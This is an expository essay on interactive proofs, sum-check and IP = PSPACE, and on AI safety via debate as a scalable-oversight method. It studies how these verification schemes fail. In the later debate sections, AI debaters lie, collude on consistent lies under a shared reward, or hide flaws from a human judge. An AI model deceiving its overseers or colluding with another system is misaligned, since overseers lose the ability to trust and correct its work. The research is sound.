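# Interactive proofs and the authority of weak verifiers over strong provers

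## What is an interactive proof, and what does it promise the verifier?

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a party with modest computing power test a claim made by a far more powerful party it has no reason to trust. Complexity theorists call the weak party the verifier and the powerful party the prover. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept a claim. The verifier asks questions, chosen partly at random, checks the answers, and then accepts or rejects the claim. If the procedure is well designed, one can prove a limit on how often the verifier will accept a false claim, whatever the prover does. The idea originated in the 1980s and developed alongside modern cryptography. AI safety researchers have since used it as a model of how people might check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

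### From written proofs to questioned provers

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that a reader checks line by line. Its formal counterpart in complexity theory is NP, the class of problems in which every true claim has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, someone who claims that a 300-digit number is not prime can give the verifier two factors to multiply.

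In 1985, two groups independently proposed proofs in which the reader can ask questions, and both published in the proceedings of the same conference. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasted proofs that fit in a book with proofs that can be "explained in class". A lecturer answers the questions students actually raise, while a book's author has to answer all possible questions in advance. In László Babai's version, the verifier was King Arthur and the prover was Merlin, a magician whom Babai later described in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted". According to Babai and Moran (1988), Babai wanted to enlarge NP just enough to include certain problems about groups of matrices, whereas Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted the widest possible class of claims that a verifier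 could check efficiently. They also wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim.

Arora and Barak (2007) show in *Computational Complexity* that asking questions does not by itself let the verifier check anything beyond NP. If the verifier chooses its questions by a fixed rule, the prover can work them all out beforehand and hand over a transcript of the whole conversation as a certificate. So the verifier has to use randomness. It also has to tolerate some risk of accepting a false statement, because with zero risk it again gets nothing beyond NP.

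### The two guarantees

A claim in this theory always has the form "x belongs to L", where x is a string of symbols that both parties can see and L is a precisely defined set of strings. The verifier V must finish in polynomial time and may toss coins. The prover P may use any strategy and any amount of computation. Arora and Barak then require two things of V:

- Completeness: if x belongs to L, there is some prover P for which Pr[V accepts] ≥ 2/3.
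- Soundness: if x does not belong to L, then for every prover P, Pr[V accepts] ≤ 1/3.

The probabilities come from the verifier's coins alone. Nothing in them depends on how often provers lie or how good they are at it.

The fractions 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention. In the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) required error probabilities that shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. The choice hardly matters, since a verifier can repeat the procedure and take the majority verdict. Starting from 2/3 and 1/3, the majority of 100 independent runs is wrong less than once in 200 times, and the error falls exponentially with more runs.

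Babai and Moran defend proofs that have a chance of error by arguing that mathematicians already accept less reliable ones. The classification of finite simple groups ran to more than 5,000 pages scattered over a century of journals. It very likely contained an oversight, and nobody could quantify the chance of a serious one. A randomized check can make its chance of error smaller than the chance of multiple hardware failures in the computer that runs it. Babai and Moran are surely right, provided that the verifier carries out the check as specified.

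### Telling two graphs apart

Arora and Barak introduce interactive proofs with a taste test. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur, who doesn't need to be able to tell them apart himself, pours the two into unmarked cups while her back is turned, choosing at random which goes on the left. She tastes them and says which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, Arthur can believe her, since someone who was guessing would manage that about once in 10^15 attempts.

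The standard mathematical example works the same way. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of the first can turn it into the second. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover writes down the renaming and the verifier checks it line by line. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because the prover must rule out every renaming, and there are about 2.4 × 10^18 of them for graphs with only 20 points. Arora and Barak give this as a problem not known to be in NP, meaning that nobody has found short certificates that work in general.

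In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave an interactive proof for graph non-isomorphism. The prover claims that two graphs, G1 and G2, are not isomorphic.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick G1 or G2.
2. It shuffles the names of the points in the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover answers "1" or "2", according to which graph it takes H to have come from.
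4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin. It rejects at the first wrong answer. After a right one it starts again with a new coin and a new shuffle, and it accepts after 20 right answers.

If the graphs differ, H is isomorphic to exactly one of them, and a prover that can test for isomorphism answers correctly every time, so completeness is perfect. If the graphs are isomorphic and the prover is lying, a random shuffle of G1 and a random shuffle of G2 produce any given H with the same probability. H therefore carries no information about the coin, and even unlimited computing power does not help. The prover can only guess, so it passes each round with probability 1/2 and all 20 with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all m shuffled graphs at once, and a lying prover still passes with probability at most 1/2^m.

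The verifier tosses coins, shuffles the vertex names and checks the prover's answers against its coin tosses, without ever testing the two graphs for isomorphism itself. If it accepts, it has strong evidence that the graphs are not isomorphic. It learns little else, including where the graphs differ, because it already knew the right answer to each question it asked.

### If the prover sees the coin

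Soundness depends on the coin in step 1 staying secret. A prover that sees the coin can repeat it back and pass every round, whether or not the graphs are isomorphic. The verifier still accepts true claims, so completeness holds, but a cheating prover can always convince it of a false one.

The verifier in this protocol must keep its coin tosses secret, but the same problem has other protocols that don't require secrecy. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that one can convert any interactive proof with secret coins into one with public coins, where the verifier's messages are just its coin tosses, by adding two messages. Arthur, the verifier in Babai's model, uses public coins from the start.

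For graphs, the public-coin method replaces guessing with counting. Renaming the points of G1 in every possible way gives one collection of graphs, and doing the same to G2 gives another. If G1 and G2 are isomorphic, the two collections are identical. If they are not, the collections share no members, so together they have twice as many. Graphs with symmetries have fewer distinct renamings, so Arora and Barak instead count pairs, each consisting of a renamed graph and one of its symmetries. A triangle has one renaming and six symmetries (counting the one that moves nothing), and a path through three points has three renamings with two symmetries each, so both yield 6 pairs. In general, a graph with n points yields n! pairs, so proving that G1 and G2 are not isomorphic means proving that the set of pairs from both graphs has 2·n! members rather than n!.

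The set is too large to list, so the verifier openly picks a random hash function, a rule that scatters the members over numbered bins, and one random bin. The prover must produce a member that lands in that bin, together with the renaming that shows it belongs to the set. This is easier if the set is twice as large. If p is the claimed size divided by the number of bins, an honest prover can succeed with probability at least 3p/4, and a lying one with probability at most p/2. The verifier repeats the test and accepts if the success rate is at least 0.6p. The prover sees every coin flip, but the two graphs have already fixed the set, so the prover can't adapt it to the flips. The coins here therefore need to be unpredictable but not secret.

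Arnon and Rothblum (2021) point out in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* that Goldwasser and Sipser's general conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. This doesn't matter in a theory where provers have unlimited power, but it could be a serious problem if the prover is an actual machine.

### What the definition takes for granted

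The one-in-a-million figure comes from a mathematical model, so it applies to a real situation only as far as the model fits that situation.

The claim in an interactive proof has to be exact. Both parties hold the same x, and x either belongs to L or does not. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether two molecules differ, and draws them as graphs with atoms as points and bonds as lines. Mirror-image molecules have isomorphic graphs, yet they can behave quite differently in the body. A verifier could correctly reject the claim "these graphs are not isomorphic" and the chemist still wouldn't know whether the molecules differ. Soundness covers only the formal claim, so somebody else has to make sure that claim matches the question that matters.

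The verifier also has to follow its procedure exactly, because small errors compound over 20 rounds. If its coin picks G1 nine times in ten, a cheating prover that always answers "1" is accepted with probability 0.9^20, about 12 percent, instead of the one in a million that the theorem guarantees. If the coin is fair but the verifier misreads one correct answer in twenty, an honest prover with a true claim passes only about 36 percent of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what program it runs, as long as it can trust that its own coin flips are random. An outsider who reads the record of 20 correct answers cannot tell whether the verifier flipped its coins honestly or agreed the results with the prover beforehand, and Babai and Moran note that third parties have trouble accepting such proofs for this reason.

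Finally, the prover can act only by sending messages, and a message can do harm only by being false. In the formal model, each party has its own workspace and random bits, so the prover cannot see the verifier's random bits or alter its program. The prover also cannot wear the verifier down, as it might a human reader, because the limit on the verifier's running time holds whatever the messages contain.

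### Acceptance and rejection

Soundness applies to every prover, including malicious, highly capable and faulty ones, but completeness guarantees only that some cooperating prover would succeed. In the graph protocol, a true claim will be rejected if the prover deliberately answers wrongly or lacks the computing power to tell the graphs apart, so rejection does not establish that the claim is false. Goldwasser and colleagues state in both versions of their paper that the definition is about "yes-instances", and that nobody has to convince the verifier that a false claim is false. A verifier that needs proof that two graphs are isomorphic must ask for it separately.

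Acceptance is much stronger evidence. Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, but the chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on what fraction of the claims it receives are true. If only one claim in a million is true, then after 20 rounds the verifier will accept about as many false claims as true ones. This is easy to fix, since 20 more rounds cut the error by another factor of a million.

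Some protocols offer a weaker kind of soundness. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish interactive proofs from what cryptographers call arguments, which guarantee soundness only against provers that run in polynomial time. Cheating is then infeasible but still possible in principle. Anyone who relies on such an argument needs some idea of how powerful the prover is, which is awkward when the prover's power is the reason for concern.

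### The AI system as prover

People who supervise AI systems face a similar problem. Developers train and assess these systems partly by having humans judge their output, which works less well as the output turns into long programs or technical arguments that the human could not have produced and cannot easily check. Scalable oversight is the name for methods by which a weaker overseer evaluates the work of a more capable AI system. Interactive proofs provably let a weak verifier check a stronger prover on some precisely stated problems, so researchers treat the AI system as the prover and the human as the verifier. This model is attractive partly because soundness assumes nothing about the prover's motives, so the overseer would not first have to find out whether the system is honest. As in any interactive proof, soundness would protect the overseer from a system that lies but would not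 make an unwilling system useful. The best-known proposal, debate, adds a second prover that argues for the opposing answer.

Whether the comparison between the verifier and a human overseer holds depends on two separate questions. The first is correctness, or how often a human in the verifier's position would accept a false claim, given that people make mistakes and most claims worth checking are not about graphs. The second is authority, or how far the human's verdict settles a question the human chose, by the human's own standard. A verifier might never accept a false claim and still decide very little if the prover chooses the claims or nobody acts on a rejection. An overseer whose veto everyone respects may still reject the wrong claims.

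## How can a weak verifier check a computation it could not perform?

The graph protocol works because renaming a graph's points hides which graph the verifier started from. Most problems have no comparable property. In late 1989 complexity theorists found a far more general method, which turns a claim about a long computation into a claim about polynomials and tests the polynomials at random points. It lets a polynomial-time verifier check computations that might take longer than the age of the universe to run. The method fails when part of the computation is a human judgment.

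### Short certificates and long computations

NP, the class of problems with short certificates, includes many searches that are hard to carry out but easy to check. To prove that a school can schedule its classes without a clash, someone can show a timetable that works. Proving that no such timetable exists is harder. The obvious proof goes through every possible timetable, and nobody knows how to shorten it in general. These "no solution exists" problems form the class co-NP.

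The class PSPACE contains both. It consists of the problems a computer can solve, in any amount of time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The time can be enormous, since a machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) states before repeating one.

A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a game of 100 moves. The claim has the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move such that..." A computer can settle it by trying every line of play in turn, remembering only the current one, but with two options at each move there are 2^100 lines. A written winning strategy is not a short certificate, because it must cover every sequence of replies, and the opponent's 50 moves allow 2^50 of those. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP,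 although nobody has proved it.

In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE. This was surprising because, two years before the discovery, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found evidence that interactive proofs might be little stronger than written ones. The reversal took less than a month, according to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes hosted at Boston University. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan had a proof system with several provers for certain counting problems. By 13 December he and three colleagues needed only one prover, and on 26 December Adi Shamir extended the result to all of PSPACE.

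Half of the theorem is easy to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can simulate every possible conversation between the verifier and the best possible prover, one at a time, and calculate the probability that the verifier accepts. Every problem with an interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE. To show that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, Shamir built on the sum-check protocol, the core of an algebraic technique from Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*.

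### The sum-check protocol

In sum-check, the prover claims to know the total of a polynomial over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. Take

g(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The available numbers are then 0 to 100. Because 101 is prime, these numbers form what algebraists call a finite field, and a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots in it, just as with ordinary numbers.

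The four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true total is 4. The verifier could add these up itself, but with 100 variables it would have to add 2^100 terms. The protocol avoids this as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s1(X), which should equal g(X,0) + g(X,1). The honest message is X + 3X = 4X.
2. The verifier checks that s1 has degree at most 1 and that s1(0) + s1(1) equals the claimed total. Here 0 + 4 = 4.
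3. The verifier picks a random number r1 from 0 to 100 and sends it.
4. The prover sends s2(X), which should equal g(r1, X). The honest message is r1 + 2·r1·X.
5. The verifier checks that s2 has degree at most 1 and that s2(0) + s2(1) equals s1(r1).
6. The verifier picks another random number r2, works out g(r1, r2) for itself, and accepts if the result equals s2(r2).

An honest prover always passes. Suppose instead that the prover claims the total is 5. It must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It can't send 4X, whose values add up to 4, but it can send 5X. The lines 5X and 4X agree only at X = 0, and any other false line would also agree with 4X in at most one point, because two different lines meet at most once. Unless the verifier picks r1 = 0, the prover has a new false claim to defend.

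Suppose r1 = 10. The prover has committed to g(10,0) + g(10,1) being 50, when it is 40. The true second polynomial, 10 + 20X, would fail the check in step 5, so the prover sends 10 + 30X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 40, which add to 50. If the verifier then picks r2 = 7, the prover's polynomial gives 220, which is 18 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10,7) = 150, which is 49 modulo 101, and rejects.

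A lying prover therefore needs a lucky number in one of two rounds, with a chance of at most 1 in 101 each time. The risk of accepting the false total is at most 2/101, just under 2 percent. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves the general bound. For a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each, over a field with |F| elements,

Pr[V accepts a false total] ≤ m·d / |F|.

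When the prover first sends a wrong polynomial, its difference from the right one has at most d roots. The two therefore agree at a random point, leaving the error undetected, with probability at most d/|F|. Adding this probability over m rounds gives the bound md/|F|, which the verifier can shrink by choosing a larger prime. With 100 variables, degree 3 and arithmetic modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10^−16, and the verifier replaces 2^100 additions with 100 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

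The whole proof depends on that single evaluation, because all the other checks compare the prover's messages with each other, and a prover can always make its messages agree. MIT's notes give an example with the polynomial x1 + x2 modulo 7, in which a cheating prover passes the check in both rounds. By the end, it has claimed that the polynomial equals 5 at the random point. The verifier evaluates the polynomial there, gets 1, and rejects.

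### From logic to polynomials

Claims about timetables and games are statements of logic, so the parties must translate them into arithmetic before using sum-check. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes a·b, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The formula "x1 or x2", for example, becomes x1 + x2 − x1·x2. Its values on the four 0/1 inputs add up to 3, which is the number of ways to make the formula true. To prove that a formula with 100 variables has no solution, the prover proves that the sum is 0. This gives an interactive proof for a co-NP problem, for which nobody knows a short written proof.

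Turning a game into a polynomial takes two more rules. "For every reply" becomes the product of the values for the two possible replies, and "there is a move" becomes the same expression as "or". Each of these steps can double the degree, so after 100 moves the polynomial might be far too long to send. The standard proof avoids this by adding rounds that replace x² with x wherever it appears. This doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, since each equals its own square, and it keeps every message short.

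The translation helps because it spreads errors out. Two logical formulas may differ on only one input out of 2^100, and a verifier testing random inputs would almost certainly miss it. The corresponding polynomials differ at nearly every point if their degree is low compared with the size of the field. In a game, it takes a skilled opponent to find the one reply that refutes a false claim of victory. *Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) describes the theorem in terms of such a game, where a verifier that moves at random has as much power as an opponent that plays cleverly.

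According to MIT, the honest prover in Shamir's protocol needs time at least 2^(S·log S) for a computation that uses S units of memory, even if the computation itself is fast. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later used sum-check to build a doubly-efficient protocol, in which the honest prover needs only feasible computation and the verifier needs far less. It works for computations written as circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. The prover's time is polynomial in the size of the circuit. The verifier's time grows mainly with the length of the input and the circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of operations that each need the result of the one before, so the verifier can check a wide, shallow circuit quickly.

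### A lawyer cannot read passage (17, 88, 3, ...)

In all of these protocols, both parties can see the formula or circuit. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a task where they can't. A developer is training a language model to write long legal contracts. To score a draft, the developer needs to know whether every passage is right, which is a matter of human judgment. Having a lawyer read the whole contract for every training example would cost too much. The developer wants the model to prove that the lawyer would approve the contract, with the lawyer reading only a few passages.

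Suppose the contract has 1,024 passages, each numbered with ten binary digits, x1 to x10. Let O(x1, ..., x10) be 1 if the lawyer would approve that passage and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that the lawyer would approve every passage, which means that the sum of O over all 0/1 inputs is 1,024. The parties can treat this as a sum-check claim, agree on a large prime and go through ten rounds, but the verifier then has to evaluate O at the random point it has chosen, perhaps (17, 88, 3, ...). No passage has that number, so the verifier can't get the value by showing the lawyer a passage.

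Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches the lawyer's judgments on all 1,024 real passages. Its value at a random point is a weighted sum of those judgments, and with a large prime, almost every point gives all of them a nonzero weight. To compute that value, the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about every passage, which is the work the protocol is meant to avoid. The prover could supply the value if it knew all the judgments, but the verifier would have nothing to check it against.

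The verifier doesn't have this problem with a formula, because it can see the formula and replace each logical operation with arithmetic, which nobody can do with a lawyer's brain. For example, it can replace "x1 or x2" with x1 + x2 − x1·x2. At the point (5, 7), this gives 78 modulo 101, which means nothing as a truth value.

Allowing approximate arithmetic doesn't help, because the claim must still concern a low-degree polynomial. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, extend the method to sums that are only approximately right, since computers round decimals. Their verifier tolerates small errors in each round, but it has the same low-degree requirement. Training a neural network to predict the lawyer's answers would help only where the network and the lawyer agree. The network is a written-down computation, so a prover could in principle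 prove what it would output for each passage, but the proof would not guarantee that the lawyer would give the same answer.

### Oracles and relativization

In complexity theory, the standard model of something that one can question but not inspect is an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. A theorem relativizes if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is, but IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

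An oracle can defeat a verifier. For example, suppose an oracle takes questions 100 bits long, and the prover claims that its answer is always "no". A machine with access to the oracle can check this claim with modest memory by asking all 2^100 questions in turn, so the problem is in PSPACE relative to the oracle. Now suppose the oracle answers "yes" to exactly one question, chosen at random. A cheating prover can send the same messages that an honest prover would send if every answer were "no". The verifier will detect the difference only if it asks that one question, and even if it asks a million questions, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^24.

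If the black box were a formula with 100 variables that the verifier could read, the same claim would be an ordinary "no solution" claim, and the verifier could easily check it with sum-check. The prover's power and the number of possible exceptions are the same in both cases, but the verifier cannot evaluate the black box at points other than 0s and 1s.

Fortnow and Sipser's 1987 evidence was an oracle relative to which some co-NP problems have no interactive proof. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that the same is true relative to almost all random oracles, which give each possible question an answer fixed in advance by a coin toss. IP and PSPACE therefore differ relative to almost all of these oracles. The title refers to a conjecture, attributed to Charles Bennett and John Gill, that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without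 an oracle. The conjecture is false because IP and PSPACE are equal without an oracle.

### Irving's heuristic

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, writing with Simon Marshall for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a heuristic that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. He reasoned that the verifier in AI safety is a human, and a human resembles an oracle. People can answer questions, but nobody can write them down as a circuit or ask them about field points.

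He had several reservations about the heuristic. He had not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result, and he allowed that someone might find an application that breaks the rule, which he would welcome because non-relativizing techniques are often more powerful. The heuristic also applies only when the verifier is something like a human. If a task has a stronger verifier, such as a program that checks formal proofs, sum-check and related techniques can be used again. And a result that relativizes might still be useless in practice. Giving everyone the same oracle captures the limits of human intuition, but it leaves out intuitions that a machine may have and can't fully justify.

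Human judgments, unlike a random oracle's answers, follow patterns, which is a fair reason not to treat the random-oracle theorem as a prediction about lawyers. A lawyer who rejects a clause on page 3 will probably reject a similar clause on page 40, and a verifier might use such patterns to ask fewer questions. But a proof that relied on these patterns would have to state them exactly, and its guarantee would fail whenever the lawyer departed from them. Nobody has an exact description of human judgment, so there is good reason to prefer a theorem that holds for every oracle where one exists.

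### No general shortcut for questions to a human

The oracle separation of IP from PSPACE concerns computations that may query the oracle an enormous number of times. A contract with 1,024 passages is short enough that the developer could pay the lawyer to read it all, so the interesting question is whether a prover can save the verifier most of that work.

A succinct argument is a protocol that lets a verifier check a computation with far less work than running it. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no succinct argument works for all computations that query a random oracle. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover, and even if a cheating prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

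Chen and colleagues' intuition is that some computations are unstable, meaning that their output depends on every one of the oracle's answers. For example, a single bad passage changes the answer to "Does the lawyer approve every passage?" from yes to no if all the others are fine. If the prover lies about one of the 1,024 passages and the verifier shows the lawyer 100 chosen at random, the verifier will miss the lie about 90 percent of the time. To catch it with 99 percent probability, the verifier would have to show the lawyer 1,014 passages. With a random oracle, the verifier can't narrow the search, because it can't infer a skipped answer from the others.

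The theorem rules out a single method that works for all computations and all oracles, but it doesn't rule out methods for special cases. Chen and colleagues give protocols for computations whose output is still correct when a few of the oracle's answers are wrong, and for oracles that are themselves low-degree polynomials. With a polynomial oracle, the verifier needs to ask only one question, at a random field point. Unlike a lawyer, a database could serve as such an oracle once someone has extended it to field points in the standard way.

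Even these protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but lacks the means to run it. The contract task meets this condition because "ask the lawyer about each passage and accept if all the answers are yes" is a complete description, whereas "find a good strategy for the company" has no such description. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem, and these include many of the tasks people would want a more capable AI system to do.

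### Adding a second prover

Theorists had also studied verifiers that question two provers who cannot communicate, as police question suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that such a verifier can check every problem in NEXP, the class whose certificates may be exponentially long. This result is called MIP = NEXP, with MIP short for multi-prover interactive proofs. The verifier asks the provers about a few places in the certificate instead of reading it all. Because the provers can't coordinate their answers, they have to stick to one fixed text. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so here the gain over written proofs is certain.

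However, the proof again encodes the certificate as polynomials, and the separation that Chang and colleagues found extends to multi-prover systems. Adding a second prover on the same side therefore doesn't remove the verifier's difficulty when the computation includes human judgments. In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made the provers opponents instead. Their theorem that debate reaches all of PSPACE does relativize, as Chen and colleagues note.

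## Why does debate set two provers against each other?

In the contract example, a prover claims that the lawyer would approve all 1,024 passages, and the verifier has no good way to find a bad one without showing her nearly all of them. Suppose the developer adds a second prover, which wins if the claim is false. This prover names one passage that it says the lawyer would reject, and she reads only that one. If she rejects it, the claim is false. If she approves it, the second prover loses. The lawyer's work drops from about a thousand passages to one, provided the second prover can find a bad passage when there is one.

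Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this kind of contest in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### The 2018 proposal

Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The developer trains both to win, usually by having a model play against a copy of itself.

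Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure at any point and be wrong, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and switching would admit defeat.

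The complete case for an answer is a tree of every objection, every reply, and so on. A debate follows a single path through this tree. If both players are strong, each steers toward the points where the other is weakest, so the outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end.

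### From a formula to a game

To see how much such a judge could decide, replace the human with a fixed program H that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 or 0. If H answers a question q on its own, it can decide only problems that are easy to solve. If Alice may first supply a statement x, the claim becomes "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1", which is the form of an NP problem, with x as the certificate. If Bob may then reply with y, the claim becomes

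∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or "there is an x such that, for every y, H outputs 1". Alice chooses x to make H output 1, and Bob chooses y to make it output 0.

For instance, let x and y be single bits, and let H output 1 if they are equal. The claim "there is an x that equals every y" is false, and Bob can always win by naming the bit that Alice did not. If Bob moves first, the claim becomes "for every y there is an x that equals it", which is true, and Alice can always win by naming the same bit as Bob. Each "there is" in a formula is a turn for Alice, and each "for every" is a turn for Bob.

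Any PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula, with the number of turns growing only polynomially with the input size. So every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge for which the player with the right answer can always win. The proof that debate can decide only PSPACE problems works as it did for IP = PSPACE, with debates in place of conversations. The two classes are therefore equal, which Irving and colleagues write as DEBATE = PSPACE.

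A short debate can settle a long computation, such as counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6.

1. Alice has to divide her 7 between the numbers 0–7 and 8–15. The true counts are 4 and 2, so she must lie about at least one half. She says 4 and 3, and Bob points to 8–15.
2. She divides her 3 into 1 for 8–11 and 2 for 12–15. Bob points to 12–15, which contains only one prime.
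3. She says that there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob points to 14–15.
4. She says that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and awards the game to Bob.

For the numbers below 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds instead of four. The judge still only has to check Alice's additions and test one number.

### Why an oracle does no harm

This argument still holds if H can consult an oracle, because the players choose ordinary 0s and 1s and H runs only on the finished debate. In sum-check, the verifier eventually needs the lawyer's opinion of passage (17, 88, 3, ...), but no such passage exists. In debate, the claim that she would approve every passage is a "for every" statement, so Bob picks the passage, and he can only pick a real one.

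Sum-check spreads an error out so that the verifier can find it with a random question, while debate leaves the error in place and depends on the opponent to point it out. This is why the theorem still holds when the judge relies on human opinion, but it also makes the guarantee weaker.

### A guarantee that needs an honest opponent

In an interactive proof, soundness holds whatever the prover does, and the verifier needs nobody's help. The corresponding guarantee in a debate is that the debater who is right (Alice if the claim is true, Bob if it is false) can win by playing honestly and well, whatever the other does.

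If Bob plays badly, a false claim can win every time. Suppose passage 612 of the contract is bad, but Bob objects to passage 40, which is fine. The lawyer approves passage 40, Alice wins, and the developer accepts a bad contract even though the lawyer made no mistake. The same happens if Bob sees the flaw and keeps quiet. Repeating the debate helps against bad luck, but it doesn't help if Bob never finds the flaw.

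In an interactive proof, the verifier rejects even a true claim if the prover won't cooperate, so rejection doesn't show that the claim is false. In a debate, Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. If the claim is true, Bob can't get the judge to reject it unless Alice makes a mistake, so rejection is stronger evidence that the claim is false.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The theorem needs no separate argument for this, because players with unlimited computing power find a refutation whenever one exists. For real systems and human judges the claim is an assumption, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. To show why it might hold, they describe a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. Alice honestly says that a small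 rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie that fits both this fact and his earlier story. In informal trials of this game, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew what they were doing.

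We can infer little from this about harder questions. Revealing the right pixel settles a dispute about a photograph, but a long technical argument may contain an error that neither side can locate, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. A much stronger Alice might also tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of the same model makes them equally capable, but refuting a lie can still be harder than telling one.

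The contest also has to stay zero-sum. The developer cannot reward both debaters only when both are honest, because the developer has no independent way to tell when they are. Two debaters that share a reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

The only experiment with machine debaters in the 2018 proposal used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest program on 88.9 percent of images when the debaters chose the pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The result is mostly of historical interest now that debaters are language models.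 The programs could not lie about a pixel, and their advantage over the judge was in what they could see rather than how well they could reason.

### The cost of being honest

In the prime-counting debate, an honest Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie. For numbers below 2^100, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps. A dishonest Alice can skip this work and make up her numbers. This difference doesn't matter in the 2018 theorem, which assumes both players have unlimited computing power, but an honest debater running on a real computer could lose because finding the lie takes too much computation.

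Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by requiring that the honest debater can win using only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, while the judge does far less work than either debater. Their protocols cover computations that can be written as a list of instructions, some of which call for a human opinion. The simplest protocol works as follows.

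1. Alice writes out a full record of the computation, including the opinion she expects the human to give wherever the instructions call for one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks up the parts of the record that this step depends on, redoes the step, and asks the human if the step is a matter of opinion.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step in her record doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing the results, so being honest takes him about as much computation as doing the task once. The human answers at most one question, however long the computation is.

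The judge in this protocol doesn't read the whole record, so Alice could change it after hearing Bob's objection. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the judge and the debaters question separate copies of Alice that cannot communicate. A copy that hasn't been told which step is in dispute, or what the other copies have said, can't adjust its answer accordingly. With a language model, the developer can create such a copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context before asking the question. The idea comes from *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP.

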